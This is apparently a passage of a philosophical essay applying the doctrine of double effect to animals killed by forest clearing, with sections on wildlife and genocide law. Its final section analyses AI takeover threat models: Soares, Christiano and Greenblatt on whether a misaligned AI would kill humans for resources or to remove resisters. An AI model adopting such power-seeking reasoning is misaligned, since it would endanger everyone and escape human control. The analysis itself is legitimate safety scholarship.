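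The company might object that its aim is to produce beef, not protein, and that soy can't provide beef. But any project's aim can be described so narrowly that there is no less harmful way to reach it, for instance as growing flowers on this particular hillside. Allowing such descriptions would make the requirement to minimise harm almost empty. A better test is what people want the beef for. If they want nourishment, crops would do. If they want the taste, the company has to argue that the taste is worth the extra 90 hectares of forest. Herders on dry land where crops fail have a different answer, because beef may be their only source of nourishment.

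The golf course produces no food. It gives members pleasure and exercise and some people jobs, but people can also play golf on former farmland. Clearing forest adds only a better view or a shorter drive, so if animals' deaths matter more than trivially, it is hard to see how the course could be justified. Its designers can leave patches of trees between the fairways, where some animals will survive, whereas a soy field leaves them very little habitat. A carefully designed course might therefore kill fewer animals than a soy field of the same size and still be harder to justify.

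The deaths were a side effect in all three projects, but in two of them this is not enough to justify the killing. The verdicts therefore do not depend on a difference in intention. They do depend on rejecting Aquinas's view that animals' deaths need no justification, since anyone who holds that view will accept all three projects.

### One clearing or all of them

Suppose the forest covers 10,000 hectares and a hundred companies each want to clear 100. Each can say that it is taking only 1% and that most animals of every kind will still have somewhere to live. But the owls need at least 2,000 hectares to sustain a population. After eighty clearings they still have enough, and after the eighty-first they die out. It would be strange to blame the eighty-first company for the whole loss, since it did the same thing as the others.

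Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effects are trivial. That seems the right way to think about the owls, because otherwise a series of clearings, each justified on its own, could destroy a population that nobody would have been justified in destroying at once.

Judging clearings one at a time also has the perverse result that later ones are easier to approve. Each clearing leaves fewer animals in the remaining patches, so the next company has fewer deaths to justify.

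But judging only the whole practice would also be a mistake. Farming as a whole easily passes a test of proportionality because it keeps billions of people alive, but a company that grows flowers for export can't claim that benefit. Similarly, a general couldn't defend a pointless raid by pointing out that the campaign as a whole was justified.

It therefore makes sense to ask both how much forest people's needs justify clearing in total and which projects have the best claim to a share of it. No single company can settle the total, but its managers can ask whether they could accept the result if everyone with an equally good reason cleared 100 hectares. Those who grow food for people with no other source could probably accept it, because there aren't many such cases. The golf company would have more trouble accepting it, because a great many other people share its reason.

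### If every side effect counted

Driving kills insects and growing wheat for bread kills mice, so if side-effect deaths need justification, almost everything we do seems to need it. But needing a justification doesn't make an act forbidden, and people who drive to work or eat bread usually have a good enough reason. The doctrine of double effect became popular partly because it allows such acts, while an absolute ban on causing harm would not.

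A more difficult version of the objection concerns harms that nobody can foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, begin with the observation that nearly any act changes who will be born. If you drive to the supermarket, you delay other drivers slightly, and some of them will conceive children at a slightly different moment, so that different children are born. Those children will later cause some deaths and prevent others, and so will their descendants. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

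1. An ordinary act will indirectly cause very many harms and very many benefits, and we have no reason to expect more of one than the other.
2. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit.
3. So the indirect effects of any ordinary act count, on balance, against it.
4. These effects are so numerous that they outweigh whatever good the act foreseeably does.
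5. So we should try to do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion is absurd and that we should therefore doubt the principles behind it. They compare daily life to rolling magic dice that save a life on a low roll, kill someone on a high roll, and pay you a dollar either way. People who believe in a constraint against doing harm would refuse to roll, but going shopping is much the same gamble, repeated many times.

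If only intended harm carried extra weight, premise 2 would be false of the shopper, who intends to harm nobody. Her unintended harms and benefits would cancel out, and she could go shopping. So the doctrine of double effect, taken alone, avoids paralysis, while a general constraint against doing harm seems to lead to it. But the doctrine alone also has the awkward result of permitting her to roll the dice for a dollar. And it permits the company to kill 20,000 animals whenever the crops do slightly more good than the deaths do harm, which few people troubled by the clearing would accept.

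Others reply that we can ignore effects we can't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that effects vary in probability, with no clear line between the foreseeable and the unforeseeable. A risk small enough to ignore when one person might die may be far too large to ignore when a million might. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but it doesn't apply to the managers' case, because their animals are nearly certain to die.

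A more promising reply is that the shopping trip was not a bad prospect for anyone. Each person alive was as likely to gain from its remote effects as to lose by them, and the shopper got her groceries, so she could seemingly justify the trip to everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply by comparing the trip to an ambulance whose computer makes it run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients. They think a town may not use such an ambulance, even though it might make everyone there safer. People who disagree about the ambulance can keep the reply. Either way, it wouldn't help the company, because the animals in the forest, if they understood the plan, could tell in advance that it was bad for them.

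MacAskill and Mogensen propose accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. If we can act in ways that make remote benefits more likely than remote harms, premise 1 no longer holds for those acts. With or without this proposal, the argument doesn't help the managers justify the clearing. If the argument succeeds, nearly every act is wrong, including the clearing. If it fails because unforeseeable harms don't count as other harms do, the foreseen deaths in the forest still need a justification.

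### If most wild lives are bad

The other objection is that clearing the forest may not harm animals overall. Many animals have far more young than can survive. Kyle Johannsen, in *Wild Animal Ethics* (2021), describes a study of common wall lizards in a French cemetery that began with 570 eggs. Only 194 lizards reached the age of one, 48 reached two, when they can breed, and 12 reached four, although a healthy wall lizard can live for ten years. Most of the others presumably starved, froze, fell ill or were eaten. Since species like this produce most of the animals that are born, Johannsen concludes that most sentient animals don't flourish, and that their lives may not be worth living.

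If wild lives are bad on balance, clearing land might prevent more suffering than it causes, because the generations that would have lived and died there never exist. Tomasik has argued for this view, and thinks habitat loss is the only realistic way to reduce wild suffering on a large scale. Fischer and Lamey consider the same possibility for farming, and write that the trouble with growing crops may then be that it doesn't kill enough animals.

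The step from "most lives are short" to "most lives are bad" is uncertain. A hatchling that dies within an hour may suffer very little, and nobody knows how much it can feel. The distress of many brief lives is also hard to compare with whatever the survivors enjoy. The objection may be right, but the managers would need much better evidence before they could use it to excuse the clearing.

Even if the total improves, the clearing still has victims. A four-year-old lizard has already survived the most dangerous part of its life and may have had several good years ahead. The clearing kills it, perhaps slowly, and the benefit is that other lizards will never exist. That may satisfy someone who thinks only totals matter for animals, but it can't satisfy someone who thinks constraints protect each animal.

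In *To Assist or Not to Assist?* (2020), Johannsen argues that destroying habitats on purpose would be wrong even if habitat loss were good for animals, because our duties not to harm are stricter than our duties to help. Even if we owe wild animals help, we may not provide it by killing them. He prefers research into safer methods, especially editing the genes of wild populations so that fewer animals are born only to die soon after birth.

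Johannsen's argument depends on death being a harm to the animals killed by habitat destruction. Fischer and Lamey mention Michael Cholbi's view that it is wrong to keep a pet alive past the point at which more life would be worse for it. If most wild animals are already past that point, killing them may not harm them, and the duty not to harm would not rule out killing them. But Cholbi was writing about painlessly killing a particular animal whose condition its owner knows. Bulldozers kill healthy animals along with sick ones and leave many to starve. Tomasik accepts that habitat destruction isn't euthanasia for the animals alive at the time, and relies on the larger number of animals it would keep from being born.

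Under Quinn's classification, the company harms the animals only indirectly. Suppose someone well-meaning flattens the same forest to spare future animals from being born. If the plan is to stop the present ones from breeding, their deaths are eliminative, which is a form of direct harm, so he would, oddly, need a stronger justification than the company does. A defender of Quinn's ranking can say that he also has a better reason, if he is right about wild animals' lives. People who find it intolerable that he should face the stricter test have a reason to doubt that intention matters as much as Quinn thought.

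The company would still have to consider which animals will live in the field that replaces the forest. Fischer and Lamey report that farming has increased the numbers of some rodents in central Argentina, and that common voles live in bean and wheat fields at densities of 90 to 362 per hectare. Field mice have three or four litters a year. If the forest is bad because its animals die young, a maize field full of mice could be worse, and the managers would have killed 20,000 animals and caused more of the same suffering.

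## How the law treats destruction that was foreseen but not aimed at

Legislators and judges have often had to decide whether people like the company's managers should answer for deaths they expected but did not want. Their decisions are an imperfect record of how societies have weighed the distinction, because lawmakers also consider what prosecutors can prove and what landowners will tolerate. Most wildlife laws cover only certain species, and they seldom protect ordinary squirrels from a bulldozer. So suppose the forest is in the United States and a pair of endangered owls nests there.

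### Whether clearing a forest "takes" an owl

Section 9 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal. The Act defines taking as harassing, harming, pursuing, hunting, shooting, wounding, killing, trapping, capturing or collecting an animal, or trying to. According to the National Law Review, offenders face suits by private citizens as well as civil and criminal penalties, including prison. A hunter who shoots a protected owl has plainly taken it. Whether managers who fell the owl's forest have also taken it depends mainly on the meaning of "harm".

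In 1981 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined harm as an act that "actually kills or injures wildlife", including significant habitat damage that killed or injured animals by disrupting their breeding, feeding or sheltering. Under that definition, the managers legally "took" any owl that starved because the forest was gone, even though they had no wish to hurt it.

Small landowners, timber companies and families who lived off logging challenged the definition. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home Chapter of Communities for a Great Oregon* (1995). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Habitat Modification and the Endangered Species Act*, the ruling settled a disagreement between two appeal courts. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, argued that the ordinary meaning of "harm" includes indirect harm, and that Congress had meant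 the Act to protect endangered species broadly. He also relied on a 1982 amendment that lets the government permit takings "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity, since Congress would hardly have created such permits if the Act had never banned incidental takings. Stevens pointed out that the challengers wanted the Court to reject the definition even for someone who drains a pond knowing that this will make a protected species extinct.

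Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but thought the definition covered only foreseeable deaths and injuries of actual animals, not speculative losses to a population. She counted preventing an animal from breeding as an injury.

Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, argued that to take a wild animal had always meant to bring it under human control by killing or capturing it, and that "harm" should fit that meaning as the other verbs in the list did. He read the ban as covering only acts "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal", not acts or omissions that injure a population indirectly and accidentally. Congress had dealt with habitat separately, by funding land purchases and restricting federal agencies. Scalia also thought it unfair to make a farmer bear the cost of preserving a species because it happened to live on his land.

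Scalia's reading combines three distinctions that philosophers keep separate: between acts and omissions, between direct and indirect causes, and between aiming at a result and causing it by accident. The last distinction leaves out the managers, who know that the owls will die but don't aim at their deaths, and the person draining the pond. Scalia's point about fairness is stronger, but it concerns who should pay to protect the owls. Someone could accept it and still think that killing the owls needs a justification.

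### Permits for incidental killing

Under the 1982 amendment, the managers could apply for a permit to take the owls. They would have to submit a conservation plan that described the likely harm, how they would limit it, and which alternatives they had rejected and why. The government may grant the permit only if the taking is incidental and the applicant will minimise and mitigate it "to the maximum extent practicable". The applicant must also have the money to carry out the plan, and the taking must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of surviving and recovering in the wild.

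These conditions resemble those of double effect, but none requires a sufficiently serious reason for causing the harm. A company that wants a golf course can get a permit on the same terms as one that wants to feed hungry people. The limit on harm also protects the species rather than individual owls, so the government may let this pair die if there are plenty of owls elsewhere.

Federal agencies face a stricter rule under section 7 of the Act. They must ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardise an endangered species or destroy habitat the government has designated as critical. The Tellico Dam in Tennessee, a test of this rule in the 1970s, would have flooded the only stretch of river where the snail darter, a three-inch fish, was then known to live. The dam was not meant to harm the fish, and the Tennessee Valley Authority had even moved some to another river. According to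 the Supreme Court's account of the case, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, the dam was nearly finished, and the trial judge, who refused to stop it, had found that abandoning the project would waste about $53 million.

The Supreme Court stopped the dam in 1978 anyway, holding that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". The traditional doctrine absolutely bans only intended killing, but here the law banned a side effect and did not let judges weigh it against the dam's benefits. Congress soon set up a committee that could exempt a project if there was no reasonable alternative and its benefits clearly outweighed those of any course that would spare the species. The committee refused to exempt Tellico, so Congress exempted the dam by name in 1979, and the Authority flooded the valley.

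### The rule of 2026

In April 2025 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed to rescind the definition of harm that *Sweet Home* had upheld. According to the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the agencies received about 358,000 comments and published a final rule on July 14, 2026, effective September 14. They put no new definition in its place.

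The agencies' reasoning depends on a change in how American courts interpret statutes. In 1995, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and courts now look for the single best reading. The agencies argue that the Court in *Sweet Home* found the old definition reasonable but did not find it the best reading, and they have adopted Scalia's reading instead. Opponents replied that the majority's arguments about the Act's text and purpose did not depend on deference. The agencies accept that habitat loss is a significant threat to many listed species, but say other parts of the Act deal with it.

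Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule* summarises a memo that the Fish and Wildlife Service issued the day the rule took effect. Under the memo, to take an animal, a person must now act deliberately on that particular living animal, and the act must affect it without any intervening cause. Changing habitat that no protected animal occupies is never a take, even if it eventually harms the species.

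The memo combines Quinn's test of intention with Fraser and MacRae's test of the causal route. The death of an owl that starves after the clearing meets neither test. The death of an owl crushed in its nest meets the causal test, because the falling tree kills it at once, but the managers did not aim the machine at the owl, so this death is apparently not a take either. The agencies still accept one kind of incidental taking. Someone fishing for ordinary salmon may unavoidably catch an endangered one. He acts on the fish deliberately, and only its endangered status is incidental.

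The practical effect is largest for people who would once have needed a permit, because they no longer have to describe what they will do to habitat or how they will limit the damage. Commenters estimated that about $483 million had gone into habitat for protected species under the old system. The agencies answered that businesses had no legitimate claim to income from an unlawful requirement. Existing permits stay valid, but new managers would no longer have the main legal reason to find out where the owls nest.

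Opponents have filed seven lawsuits. According to Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of "Harm"*, 21 state attorneys general filed one of them. In the states' complaint, the California Attorney General stresses that the Act defines taking broadly and that the agencies had long accepted that damaging habitat can harm animals. Mehta (2026), in *Feds Say End Of Chevron Deference Justifies ESA 'Harm' Rule*, reported on October 8 that the agencies had told judges in California and South Carolina that the end of *Chevron* deference justified the change. The rule was therefore in force in the autumn of 2026, but its legality was still in dispute.

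The word "harass" may give opponents another argument. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that the Fish and Wildlife Service's separate definition of the word remains in force, and it covers an "intentional or negligent act or omission" that makes injury likely. In a polar bear case quoted in a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) memo, a court held that "intentional" describes the act, not the injury. Felling a forest is an intentional act, so it is hard to see how the agencies can keep this definition and also require every taking to be aimed at an animal.

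American law has long required an aim to harm the animal when no injury has yet occurred. In *Humane Soc'y of the United States v. Kienzle* (vLex), a court held that people who set traps for cougars were not attempting to take the endangered wolves that the traps might catch. Intention has to matter in such cases because, without an injury, only the person's aim can show what they were attempting.

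Section 7 still obliges federal agencies to consider harms that nobody intends. Nossaman's *Court Rejects Narrow “Agency Action” Definition Under The ESA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal court in Hawaii threw out the government's approval of a sale of seabed mining leases near American Samoa. Officials had considered only the first surveys, which were unlikely to hurt whales or turtles. The court required them to consider the whole project, including the mining. A private company clearing its own land with no federal money or permit has no duty under Section 7.

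### Birds in oil tanks and frogs in a Swedish forest

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 makes it a crime to kill protected birds "by any means or in any manner". Prosecutors have used it against companies that killed birds without meaning to, and BP agreed to pay $100 million under it after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Appeal courts disagree about whether the Act covers such unintended deaths. In 2010 one court allowed the prosecution of oil operators whose equipment trapped birds, as long as they could have foreseen the deaths. In 2015 another overturned an oil company's conviction for ducks that died in its uncovered tanks, because the company had not deliberately done anything to the ducks. The second court worried that a broader reading might make people criminals when birds were killed by their windows, cars or cats.

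The U.S. government has changed its reading of the Migratory Bird Treaty Act several times. The Fish and Wildlife Service's *Regulations Governing Take of Migratory Birds* (January 2021) limited the ban to actions directed at birds, their nests or their eggs. The Biden administration revoked this rule later that year, and in April 2025 the Interior Department's lawyers restored the narrow reading. The dispute has mostly concerned birds that die in tanks or on power lines. In 1991 an appeal court held that loggers who destroy birds' habitat don't take the birds under the Act, so even the broader reading offered little protection to birds that starve after losing their habitat.

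Britain takes a middle course, which would also answer the worry about windows and cats. The Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 makes it an offence to kill a wild bird intentionally, but a defendant can escape conviction by showing that the killing was "the incidental result of a lawful operation and could not reasonably have been avoided". A manager who fells trees with nests in them therefore has to show that she couldn't reasonably have waited until the nests were empty, as well as that she was after the timber.

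The European Union's Habitats Directive bans the "deliberate" killing of certain species, and the EU's Court of Justice has read that word very differently from Scalia. The court had already held that someone kills deliberately if he intends the death or at least accepts that it may happen. In 2021, in a case about a plan to clear-cut a forest with moor frogs in the Swedish municipality of Härryda, it ruled that the ban could apply to forestry even though the purpose of forestry is obviously not to kill anything, and even if the felling wouldn't threaten the species as a whole. The managers would fall under this ban, so a clearing that doesn't count as a taking in the United States can be a deliberate killing in Sweden.

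### Murder without wanting a death

When the victims are human, English law is also reluctant to accept a killer's defence that he did not want the result. Murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son across a room, fracturing the baby's skull, but did not want to kill him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that in such a case a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised it. The trial judge had told the jury that a "substantial risk" was enough, so the Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter.

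Under this test, a man who blows up an airliner in mid-air to collect the insurance on a parcel can be guilty of murder, even if he would be delighted for the passengers to survive. Sarch's two arsonists could both be guilty of murder, although Alan only foresaw the death. The *Model Penal Code* (1962), on which many American states have based their criminal law, distinguishes purpose from knowledge but treats killing someone purposely or knowingly as murder.

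The tactical bomber's raid would seem to be murder too, unless something justifies it. English judges faced a similar problem in 2000, when surgeons asked whether they could separate conjoined twins. The operation would save one girl and certainly kill the other, but without it both would die within months. Two of the three appeal judges held that the surgeons would legally intend the death because it was certain. The court still allowed the operation. One of those two judges relied on necessity, which requires that the act prevent an inevitable and irreparable evil, do no more than is reasonably necessary and cause no disproportionate harm. Double effect sets much the same requirements for side effects, but the judge applied them to a death he counted as intended.

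### Intent to destroy a group

Foresight counts for less in the law of genocide. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the killer has an "intent to destroy" the group, in whole or in part, as such. Deliberately imposing on a group conditions of life "calculated to bring about its physical destruction" can also be genocide. This could describe driving a people off the land that feeds it, but only if the destruction is intended.

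States rarely announce an intent to commit genocide, so courts usually have to infer it. In Bosnia's case against Serbia (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point only to that intent. The court found genocide at Srebrenica but not in the wider campaign, and held that driving a group out of a territory is not in itself genocide. In Croatia's case (2015), it explained that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference. Its 2024 orders in South Africa's case against Israel were provisional and did not decide whether Israel had such an intent. The question arises again in the Gambia's case against Myanmar over the Rohingya, which the court heard in January 2026. Six states, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, had urged the court not to set the standard so high that findings of genocide become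 nearly impossible.

The legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt argued for a lower standard in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent* (1999). He thought that the Convention's drafting history did not clearly require purpose. He also worried that a purpose requirement would excuse people who follow orders or kill for private reasons, though they understand what will happen to the group. Under his proposal, someone who commits one of the listed acts has genocidal intent if he acts to further a campaign against members of the group and knows that the campaign's goal or "manifest effect" is the group's destruction. The main objection is that genocide would lose what distinguishes it from other mass killing. But his standard still requires the campaign to target the group's members, so a government that flooded a valley for electricity, knowing that a people living there would not survive as a group, would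 probably not be guilty.

Courts have kept the purpose requirement for the main perpetrators, but knowledge can make someone an accomplice. In 2004 the appeal judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić had known what his colleagues intended at Srebrenica and had let them use his troops, but did not share their aim. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

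### Peoples destroyed for their land

The purpose requirement has given governments a defence like the managers'. In *Genocide* (1981), the sociologist Leo Kuper quotes Brazil's reply to accusations about killings of Indigenous people in the Amazon. Brazil said the killings were not genocide because the killers had acted for economic reasons, "solely to take possession of the lands of their victims". Brazil was confusing motive with intention. People who kill a community to empty its land intend the deaths as a means, just as a gamekeeper who shoots foxes does. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal have also held that wanting an economic benefit doesn't exclude genocidal intent.

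The historical cases are harder when settlers destroyed people mainly by occupying their land. In *Relations of Genocide* (1987), Tony Barta wrote that officials in Australia often said they wanted to protect Aboriginal people while letting sheep farmers spread over their land. Hunger, disease and violence followed. Barta argued that historians should stop making genocide depend on intention and look at the relations between the two societies, since the sheep farmers' way of life was incompatible with the survival of the people already there. British officials could not claim ignorance after 1837, when a House of Commons committee reported that settlement was taking native peoples' land and reducing their numbers.

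Patrick Wolfe, in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), argued that settlers got rid of Indigenous people mainly to gain access to territory. He contrasted settlers in the United States with slaveholders, who profited from having more slaves and so counted anyone with an African ancestor as black. Settlers profited from there being fewer Indians, so they made it easy for people to stop counting as Indian. In Quinn's terms, slavery is opportunistic and settlement eliminative. Wolfe thought that settler colonialism always tends to eliminate the people on the land, though not always by genocide, since governments can also remove children or dissolve tribes.

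In *Were American Indians the Victims of Genocide?* (2004), Guenter Lewy rejected the charge of genocide for North America as a whole, because imported diseases caused most of the deaths and the settlers did not intend the epidemics. He accepted that some massacres might count as genocidal, but called the overall outcome a tragedy and not a crime. His argument is strong against a finding of genocide under the Convention, but much weaker as a case that there was no crime, because settlers and governments also drove people from their homes on purpose, and hungry, displaced people die more easily of disease.

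A. Dirk Moses takes a position between the two sides in *An Antipodean Genocide?* (2000). He argues that the colonisation of Australia did not begin with a plan to destroy anyone, but became genocidal at particular times and places, when Aboriginal people resisted and settlers and officials responded by trying to exterminate them. A farmer moves from incidental to deliberate harm in the same way when he starts shooting the pigs that come back for his maize. But unlike pigs, Aboriginal people could claim the land and refuse to give it up, so the settlers intended at least one serious wrong, the theft of the land, before they intended any deaths.

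### Ecocide

Some lawyers want mass destruction of nature to be a crime even when it isn't the goal. In June 2021 a panel of experts convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed adding ecocide to the crimes that the International Criminal Court can try. The panel defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the crime to the court's member states in 2024.

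Under this definition, an executive who would have preferred to leave the forest standing could be guilty, even if she wasn't certain of the damage. The panel left room for a justification by defining "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. Someone whose act is already unlawful can't use this proportionality test. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objected that weighing damage against human benefits makes a crime against nature depend on human interests. The company's 100 hectares would almost certainly be too small to qualify, unless a whole species or ecosystem depended on them.

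These laws usually treat destruction that someone foresaw but did not aim at as a lesser wrong, though seldom as no wrong. The person who caused it may need a permit, may have to show that she couldn't have avoided it, or may be guilty of a less serious crime, as Krstić was. *Woollin* and the Swedish forest case are stricter, since they let certain or accepted deaths count as intended or deliberate, while the American rule of 2026 is more lenient and lets landowners destroy habitat without a permit. The pattern is some evidence that people in many societies see a moral difference, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. It is often easier to recognise purpose than to prove knowledge, and lawmakers may hesitate to punish ordinary farming and building. Landowners and settlers have also had far more influence over these laws than the animals and peoples they displaced, which probably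 explains some of the leniency.

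## How humans would die in scenarios of AI catastrophe

Laws on endangered species and ecocide deal with destruction by humans. In scenarios of AI catastrophe, humans are in the position of the owls and squirrels, living in a place that a more powerful agent wants to use. Two familiar images of such a catastrophe describe different ways of dying.

In a 2015 online question session, a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking what morals to teach students interested in AI. Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* records his answer that the risk was competence, not malice. He said a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals conflicted with theirs. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in a region due to be flooded for a hydroelectric project by someone who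 doesn't hate ants.

In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Both images describe killing without ill will, but only the ants die as a side effect, like the animals in the flooded valley. The AI in Yudkowsky's image kills opportunistically, like the hunter, because it wants people's atoms and would lose them if people moved away. Ants could escape the dam by climbing to higher ground, but an AI that wanted people's bodies would have a reason to follow them.

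### Why an indifferent AI would kill anyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives several reasons why an AI that didn't care about people at all wouldn't leave them alone. The victims play a different role in each case.

One reason a superintelligent AI might kill people is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The sun holds far more, but the AI could take both. People are part of the biosphere, so the AI would be using their bodies as fuel. It might also surround the sun to collect its output, and people would die as a side effect when the Earth froze. Finally, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become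 a rival. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than guarding against this, in which case the AI would be killing them to remove an obstacle.

Soares also says people haven't killed all the cows because nobody can yet rearrange the material in a cow into something more useful. There were far fewer horses after the car was invented, and many of those that remain are alive because people like them. An AI that liked having people around might keep them alive too. But Soares thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which is to give AI systems goals that fit what people want.

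In the main reply to the post, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, says he thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He criticises Soares for not estimating how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guesses the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. The largest disadvantage to the AI of sparing people would be the delay from keeping the Earth habitable, which he guesses is closer to a month than a year. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more.

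Christiano thinks that many possible AIs would care enough about people to spend a tiny fraction of their resources on keeping them alive. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, preventing the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He considers it possible that a completely indifferent AI would kill people for resources, but less likely than three other causes of extinction: war between AIs, killings by weak AIs trying to seize power, and AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival, such as a dislike of people or a great hurry.

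Soares answered that he had only meant to show what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to replace people with something it liked better. The two agree that complete indifference would probably be fatal, but disagree about how likely such indifference is.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, but that the AI would do so only if it cared enough to give them up. It suggests that training on human writing might give an AI about as much concern for humans as people would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone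 Dies*. They argue that even an AI that valued fascinating things would find more fascinating uses for the matter and energy in human beings. They "mostly" expect it to kill everyone, though it might keep records of people or occasionally run simulations of them.

### Three causes of death and some guesses

Ryan Greenblatt gives rough estimates for these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort and very speculative. His estimates assume that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die, averaging over the possible outcomes, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He distinguishes three causes of death.

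| Cause of death | Guessed chance that it causes extinction | Role of the people who die |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industrial expansion | 15% | Mostly none |
| Killing that helps AIs take or keep power | 5%, if expansion hasn't already caused extinction | Obstacle |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | Their death or alteration is the goal |

He thinks the last cause is unlikely, but an AI might end up with preferences about people because people were so prominent in its training. He also counts some changes as deaths, such as rewiring a person's brain without consent so that they approve of the AI.

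If Greenblatt's guesses are right, about three-fifths of the extinction risk comes from expansion, but not all of those deaths would be side effects. His examples of expansion include boiling the oceans, taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials, and killing people who are mildly in the way. Deaths from the boiling oceans would be a side effect, but an AI that took people apart along with the rest of the biosphere would be using them, and one that killed people for being in the way would be removing them. Greenblatt groups deaths by what the AIs were doing, so the chance of a purely incidental extinction must be somewhat below 15% on his figures.

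### If people resist

One objection to this picture is that people would fight back if an AI began heating the oceans. An AI that met serious resistance would have a reason to destroy the resisters. Killing that began as a side effect would then become eliminative, as it did when pigs returned to the maize and when Aboriginal people resisted settlers.

For the deaths to remain a side effect, the AI would have to take all power from people before the damage became obvious, do so without killing most of them, and then care too little about them to slow down its factories. Fairly few scenarios would meet all three conditions. An AI that cared enough to take power gently would probably accept a short delay afterwards, and one that didn't care at all might kill people at the start because that was easier.

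The objection is weaker if the AI is so powerful that resistance doesn't matter. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter beneath Soares's post says that several superintelligent police officers for every human being would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. Similarly, people building a dam have no reason to hunt ants just because ants may bite them. The risk of deliberate killing is therefore probably greatest when AIs are strong enough to attempt a takeover but not strong enough to be sure of winning.

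An AI that killed people who resisted it could not justify the killings as self-defence. In Aquinas's account, the defender is responding to an attack, but here the people resisting would be the defenders, because the AI would already be destroying what they lived on. If the AI had expected resistance and prepared for it, the killings would also have been part of its plan from the start.

### Deaths that no one intends

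In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman (2025) classify scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, an AI or no one. They illustrate each category with a story, which they present as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction.

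In the story where humans die without any intention to kill them, robots take over nearly all work and gain legal rights in more and more countries. They become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. Machines don't eat, so covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops, and pollution that harms only people increases in some regions. Within a few years after farming ends, most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects.

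These people die much as the squirrels did, although it is harder to say whether anyone killed them. If the robots had been growing the food and then stopped, McMahan's test would suggest that they let people die, like the villager who no longer puts out hay for the deer. If the robots took over fields that people could have farmed, they killed those people. If they bought the fields fairly, Woollard's emphasis on whose resources the fields were might imply that they only let people starve. This seems far too lenient when the buyers know that the sellers' neighbours will have nothing to eat, but many ordinary purchases could together leave the neighbours without food, without any single buyer causing it.

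Scenarios classed as unintentional can also include deliberate killing. In this story, some humans protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests. Those deaths are eliminative, but the story still counts as unintentional because the famine would have killed nearly everyone anyway.

If someone intends to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman classify the whole omnicide as intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer's intent towards one victim also covers others who die. The doctrine of double effect instead considers each group of victims separately. If an AI killed a few thousand people who could have stopped it, and billions then died because nobody was left to run the services they depended on, the doctrine could treat the billions as victims of a side effect. Their deaths would be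 no easier to justify, because the AI would have caused them by murder.

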